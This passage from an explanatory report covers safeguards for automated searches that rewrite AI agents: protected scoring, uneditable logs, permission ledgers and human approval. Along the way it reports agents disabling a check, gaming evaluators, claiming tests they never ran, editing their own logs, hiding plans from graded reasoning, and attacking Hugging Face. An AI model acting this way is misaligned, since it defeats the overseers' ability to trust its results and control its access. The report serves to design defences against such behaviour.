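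This preserves what the agent intended, which is very useful when somebody wants to remove an edit months later. But it can't preserve a reason that nobody wrote down. For example, a rule that the customer-service agent must never discuss a certain product might date from a lawsuit that only two people in the company remember.

Review is one way such knowledge spreads. He and colleagues describe code review as a way to share knowledge as well as find defects, and they cite research in which AI-generated code weakened developers' understanding of their own software. If people stop reading the changes, the company may have a complete record but nobody who knows which parts matter. None of these studies measured how much a team forgets when it stops reviewing changes to a harness.

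### Answering for the result

A company that automates the decision to release an agent is still responsible for the result. Somebody has to explain a harmful decision, compensate the people it affected and change the process. Partly for this reason, ALP leaves the release decision to a person, since an untested version could affect real customers. But a person who sees only a pass rate and a cost has little basis for refusing. Approval without an explanation is also inadequate, because it records who approved the change without showing that anyone understood it.

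Outside reviewers can ask whether the people in charge have good grounds for their conclusions. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR raised problems that an automated check of the survey's arithmetic would have missed. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and it pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

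Outside reviewers need to see the evidence, and the public may not be able to check their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential material, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. More broadly, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that almost all the evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to publish. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors, which would help if they can report what they find.

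### The case for less review

There are good arguments for letting a search run without people checking each step. It produces code and text, which people can read, whereas a change to a model's weights is a long list of numbers. If a team can read the winner properly before using it, it doesn't have to inspect all 60 candidates in a search. The "environment snapshot" that Meta-Harness discovered, for example, took about 80 lines of code.

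An acceptance gate also applies the same standard to every candidate, unlike human reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The growth in silent approvals suggests that many reviewers are short of time, which may make them even less reliable. But a gate also repeats its mistakes. If it doesn't check for unjustified refunds, it will miss them in every candidate, while one of several inconsistent reviewers might notice them.

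The strongest evidence for reducing human review comes from Chen and colleagues' automated researchers. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for fixing one of seven unwanted model behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The agents' methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

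Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance during the search may add very little if the score is good.

The comparison between agents and people favoured the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. The agents also worked only on problems that benchmarks could already measure. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

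Kirgis and colleagues got a very different result with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Probably the most important of the many differences between the tasks is that one group of agents had a carefully designed score to raise, while the other had to decide what would count as a good answer. Most harness searches resemble the first case once they are running, so a team can reasonably stop reviewing individual candidates before it stops reviewing the choice of score or the version it plans to release.

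A team that wants to drop the final review too should first measure how often that review finds a serious fault. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about $3/q$ consecutive clean audits, where $q$ is the highest error rate at which skipping review would be acceptable. This follows from the chance of seeing no faults in $n$ audits if the true rate is $q$:

$$(1-q)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

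If a team can accept one serious fault in 100 changes, it needs to audit about 300 changes and find no serious faults to be reasonably confident that it is within that limit. The eight-day search in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* accepted seven edits, and at that rate 300 would take almost a year. The calculation assumes that the auditors find every serious fault and that later changes resemble the earlier ones. The second assumption may not hold for an agent that keeps rewriting itself over that period.

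## Which safeguards can keep scoring independent of the agent being scored?

The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled a check did so without changing the scoring functions, so a search has to protect everything the score depends on. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the editable harness must never control its own permissions, its grader or its audit logs. Ordinary engineering can enforce most of this with little effort, but deciding who may change a faulty evaluator is harder.

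### One protected loop

Suppose a company is searching for a better version of its customer-service agent. The search runs on a server that neither the meta agent nor the candidates can edit:

1. The meta agent reads the code, scores and traces of earlier candidates and writes a new one in its own workspace.
2. It sends the server the version number of the new candidate.
3. The server copies that version into a clean sandbox, gives it the permissions on a list that people maintain, and runs it on the search tasks.
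4. The server records every tool call, then passes the results to the scoring code, which runs somewhere else.
5. Promising candidates also run on hidden validation tasks. The meta agent learns only whether they passed.
6. The winner runs once on the final test set, and a person decides whether to deploy it.

HarnessBank's fixed kernel and AgentDiscover's separate server already provide some of these safeguards, and VeRO provides several more. According to Ursekar and colleagues, VeRO's evaluator fetches the exact saved version of the code that the meta agent names, runs it and stores the results, so each score can be traced to a known version.

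### Scoring code and hidden tests

The scoring code stays in storage that the agents can't write to, so they can't change it to save an accuracy of 1.0 in place of the real one. The answers and hidden tasks stay where the agents can't read them. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if an agent ignores its instructions. VeRO also stops the meta agent from switching the task agent to a stronger model, which would raise the score without improving the harness.

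A locked evaluator can still reward the wrong thing. If it counts every happy customer as a success, a candidate that gives away refunds will score well without any tampering. During their experiments, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found and corrected several evaluators used in earlier projects that programs could game. The sandbox may also contain the answers, so Shah and Kathrotia removed the repository's history from theirs.

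The main drawback of secrecy is that it deprives the meta agent of useful information. In one Meta-Harness experiment, access to full traces led to far better candidates, so the protected loop lets the meta agent read everything about the search tasks and hides only the validation and final tasks.

### Logs that the platform writes

In this loop, a candidate can use a tool only by sending a request to the server, which runs the tool and records the call and the result. If a candidate reports that six tests passed when it ran none, the record will contain no test calls. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which agents in commercial coding tools could change or delete their own local logs. Storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let existing ones be changed or deleted would prevent this.

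Somebody still has to check whether the recorded actions were right. For example, the record can show that the agent granted a refund, but not whether the customer was entitled to one. The logs take up little space, about 40 megabytes for 10 million tokens. The engineering is harder, because any tool that bypasses the server leaves a gap in the record. The company also has to protect the customer data in logs that it can't edit.

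### Permissions that no edit can widen

Shah and Kathrotia recommend that a modified harness should never have broader access to files, networks or other programs than its parent. The server applies the list of permissions each time it starts a candidate, so a request for more access fails even if it would raise the score.

The limit doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it already has. If an agent may refund up to $50 without approval, an edit could make it issue such a refund for every complaint. The limit also rules out some good designs. For instance, the agent might do much better if it could read delivery records, but the search can't test such a design by itself. The meta agent should therefore be able to request more access, with a person deciding whether to grant it.

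### A final test set used once

The final test works only if the team accepts the result. If the winner does badly and the team adjusts the search and then reuses the same tasks, those tasks become another validation set.

This means the final test takes a lot of work, because each new release needs several hundred new tasks for a precise measurement. The team can add these tasks to the search set afterwards. But new tasks won't reveal a fault in the scoring code that affects every task in the same way.

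### Re-testing when the rules change

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that outdated scores can keep an unsafe design in use. The researchers had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permission before acting. The original program checked every time. One rewritten version checked less often by saving the answer until the user's access token changed, and it passed all the tests. The researchers then introduced a new kind of permission that someone else could withdraw without changing the token. Programs that relied on saved answers kept acting after permission was withdrawn, while the original program remained correct.

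When 48 searches built partly from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code selected programs by old scores, 22 ended with an unsafe program, although each of those 22 archives also contained a correct one. After the researchers updated the scores and continued the searches, none of the 48 ended with a program that was unsafe on the same tests. On new combinations of events, three of the final programs were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores. All 22 failures came from searches that used GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same problem occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a separate experiment with an existing permission engine.

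Another experiment, with 72 searches, separated the choice of which program to edit from the choice of which program to run.

| What the search re-tested under the new rules | Unsafe final programs | Fully correct final programs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 32 |
| Only the program to edit next | 22 | 32 |
| Only the program to run | 0 | 72 |
| Both | 0 | 72 |

Re-testing a full archive of 60 candidates on 100 tasks would cost about $1,080 at 18 cents per attempt, the cost in HarnessFlow's bug-fixing search. A company that can't afford to re-test its whole archive should at least re-test any candidate it is about to run.

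Many gates keep the current design when they reject all the new ones, which is dangerous if the current design has also failed. This happened 14 times in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Each time, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while going back to the original restored safety. The original could be out of date after a rule change, so it has to pass the current tests too. If no version passes, the company should switch the agent off and have people answer the complaints.

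Restarting the editing from an older version may also be better. Zhang and colleagues gave models six more rounds to repair 42 failed programs. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed program, compared with only one when they had edited the original.

The searches still found useful improvements under these safeguards. In the main experiment, those with full testing ended with correct programs that cost at least 43 per cent less to run, on average, than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings if a program runs only briefly. The tasks were also small, and the tests were assumed to be right. Every search began with a correct program, whereas a company may have no version of its customer-service agent that it knows to be correct.

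Shah and Kathrotia point out that read-only storage prevents tampering, while re-testing an archive mostly detects existing problems. The permission limits therefore have to contain any damage until someone re-tests the archive.

### A person's approval

The server should wait for a person's approval before it deploys a design, widens a permission or changes the evaluator. Otherwise a change could take effect just because it raises the score. The person needs to see the code, the test results, the version of the evaluator and any request for new access. Even then, they may approve a change without understanding it, as the growth in silent approvals of pull requests suggests.

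The delay is usually acceptable because these decisions are rare. The eight-day search accepted seven of 99 rewrites, so having a person approve each accepted rewrite would have required less than one decision a day. The delay would be a much bigger problem for a company that wants its agent to adapt within minutes.

### When the evaluator needs improving

Suppose the company also has a bug-fixing agent and discovers two faults in the hidden tests. Some tests check only one input, so they accept fixes that work only for that input. Others require an error message to have exact wording, so they reject correct fixes that word it differently. The company corrects both faults in a new version of the evaluator. Agents A and B have each attempted the same 100 bugs, and the server re-scores their saved patches.

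| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under the old evaluator | 62 | 57 |
| Wrong fixes that the new evaluator rejects | −14 | −4 |
| Correct fixes that the new evaluator accepts | +2 | +5 |
| Passes under the new evaluator | 50 | 58 |

Agent A was five bugs ahead and is now eight behind, although neither agent has changed. If the company replaces A with B and updates the evaluator on the same day, its records will show a drop from 62 to 58. The two causes can be separated:

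$$58-62=(58-50)+(50-62)=8-12$$

The new agent is 8 points better, and the new evaluator scores the old agent 12 points lower than the old evaluator did. If the new evaluator were more lenient instead, the same mix-up could make a worse agent look better.

Freezing the evaluator avoids this confusion, but the search keeps choosing agents like A. The longer it runs, the more chances it has to find designs that exploit the faulty tests. Freezing is reasonable for a search that lasts a few days, but much less so for one that lasts months.

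A separate team or model can correct faults in the evaluator, but it needs a measure of success other than the agents' scores, because an evaluator that gives higher or lower marks isn't necessarily better. One solution is to have people judge a sample of past attempts by hand, then accept a new evaluator only if it agrees with them more often than the old one does. Judging 200 attempts at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours. The meta agent can report suspected faults, since it reads more traces than anyone else, but it shouldn't approve the correction. A different model is a better reviewer than a copy of the meta agent, though even the best automated auditors miss some tampering and flag some harmless edits.

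Scoring the old candidates under both versions shows where the versions disagree, though not which one is right. In the example, they disagree on 16 of A's patches and nine of B's, so a reviewer has to check 25 results instead of 200. Rescoring takes little work if the server has saved the patches. If a new rule, such as a limit on refunds, would change how an agent behaves, the agents have to run again.

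These methods work best together. The company can freeze the evaluator during a search, have a separate team revise it between searches, and re-score the archive before the next search. Every stored score should include the evaluator's version number. If someone finds a serious safety fault, the search should stop immediately.

### What mathematics can guarantee about the scores

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 result that agents can modify themselves and keep "probably approximately correct" guarantees if the set of designs they can reach has bounded complexity. Such a guarantee means that measured performance is very likely to be close to true performance, whatever mix of tasks the agent faces. For ordinary learning programs, classical theory also shows that no such guarantee is possible if the complexity is unbounded.

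The simplest case is a finite set of $N$ designs. By a standard bound, all of their scores will be within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of tasks $n$ satisfies

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}$$

The table gives the number of tasks needed for 95 per cent confidence that the scores are within five percentage points.

| How the search uses the tasks | Designs to allow for | Tasks needed |
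|---|---|---|
| One final measurement of one design | 1 | 738 |
| Choosing among 60 designs written in advance | 60 | 1,557 |
| Answering pass or fail 20 times | About 1 million | 3,511 |
| Showing full results to an agent that can write any patch of 250 characters | $2^{2000}$ | About 278,000 |

The protected loop reveals only a pass or a fail on the validation tasks, for the reason given in the third row. Twenty such answers can form about a million different sequences, so feedback from the hidden tasks can lead the search to at most about a million different winners. If the loop revealed full results, the bound would have to cover every patch the agent might write.

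These are worst-case figures, and searches using far fewer tasks have found designs that work on new ones. RRSI's limits on edits reduce the number of designs the search can reach, which fits the theory but doesn't provide a formal guarantee. The bound also assumes that the tasks are independent samples of the work the agent will do later, and that the score measures what the company wants.

### Dividing permissions among an agent's descendants

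A rule that no edit can widen an agent's permissions isn't enough if one agent becomes several. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units of money. If two modified copies each keep its permissions, neither can do more than the original, but together they can spend 200. One copy might also be able to read sensitive data while the other can send messages outside the company, so together they could do something that nobody authorised.

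Zhu and Wang propose an outside ledger that divides permissions instead of copying them. Suppose the agent has spent $30 of its $100 when it splits in two. The copies then have to share the remaining $70. In general,

$$\text{money spent so far}+\text{allowances of all active copies}\le\text{original grant}$$

The ledger switches off the old agent and activates its successors in a single step, so a crash can't leave both generations running. Withdrawing a permission from an agent also withdraws it from every descendant that depends on it, including any that were offline at the time. Restoring an old version creates a new entry in the ledger and doesn't bring back money already spent. A new version can reuse code from several earlier ones but inherits permissions from only one.

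The proofs depend on ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every important action passes through software that checks the ledger. The ledger must also completely record which agent came from which, nobody may rewrite that record, and the descriptions of actions must include every detail that the rules depend on. If an agent has an unregistered route to the payment system, the guarantee doesn't apply. The proofs also don't cover whether the evaluator's judgements are correct.

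Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 prepared decisions, using two ways of sending requests, and it gave the expected answer every time. But the prototype doesn't verify who sends each request, and the proofs rely on a real system doing so. The results therefore show that the rules can work in software, but they don't show that a company could rely on this prototype.

### What OpenAI has proposed

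Developers have started to describe similar protections for training, where the agent's own weights change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as an organised and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, so its initial guidelines are much weaker than a binding promise.

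According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. They don't cover a harness search with fixed weights, but many of the same measures would help there.

| OpenAI's guideline for training | Use in a harness search |
|---|---|
| Store agents' transcripts where nobody can rewrite them | Applies directly |
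| Attack the sandbox and connected services to find gaps | Applies directly |
| Monitor actions live and pause the run after a serious alert | Applies directly |
| Clean up the tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them | Applies, but affects which designs survive and not the model's habits |
| Hide the model's reasoning from automated graders | Applies in part |
| Track whether models recognise tests, and set limits that block a run | Mostly a job for the model's developer |

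The guideline on hidden reasoning matters most in training. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out its real plans, and monitors that read the reasoning will then miss them. A harness search doesn't train the model, but it could select a prompt that has the same effect. Hiding the reasoning from the grader is therefore sensible there too, while letting a separate monitor read it.

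These measures have slowed OpenAI down. In August 2026, OpenAI said that many workloads involving its Astra models were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, and it acknowledged that its requirements delay new models.

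According to the November post, OpenAI's monitoring now extends beyond training to every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools, which would presumably include a harness search by its own staff. OpenAI also concluded from its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. The protected loop also depends on a sandbox. A company can limit the damage from a breach by keeping the logs and the final test set on separate machines, with passwords that the search server doesn't have.
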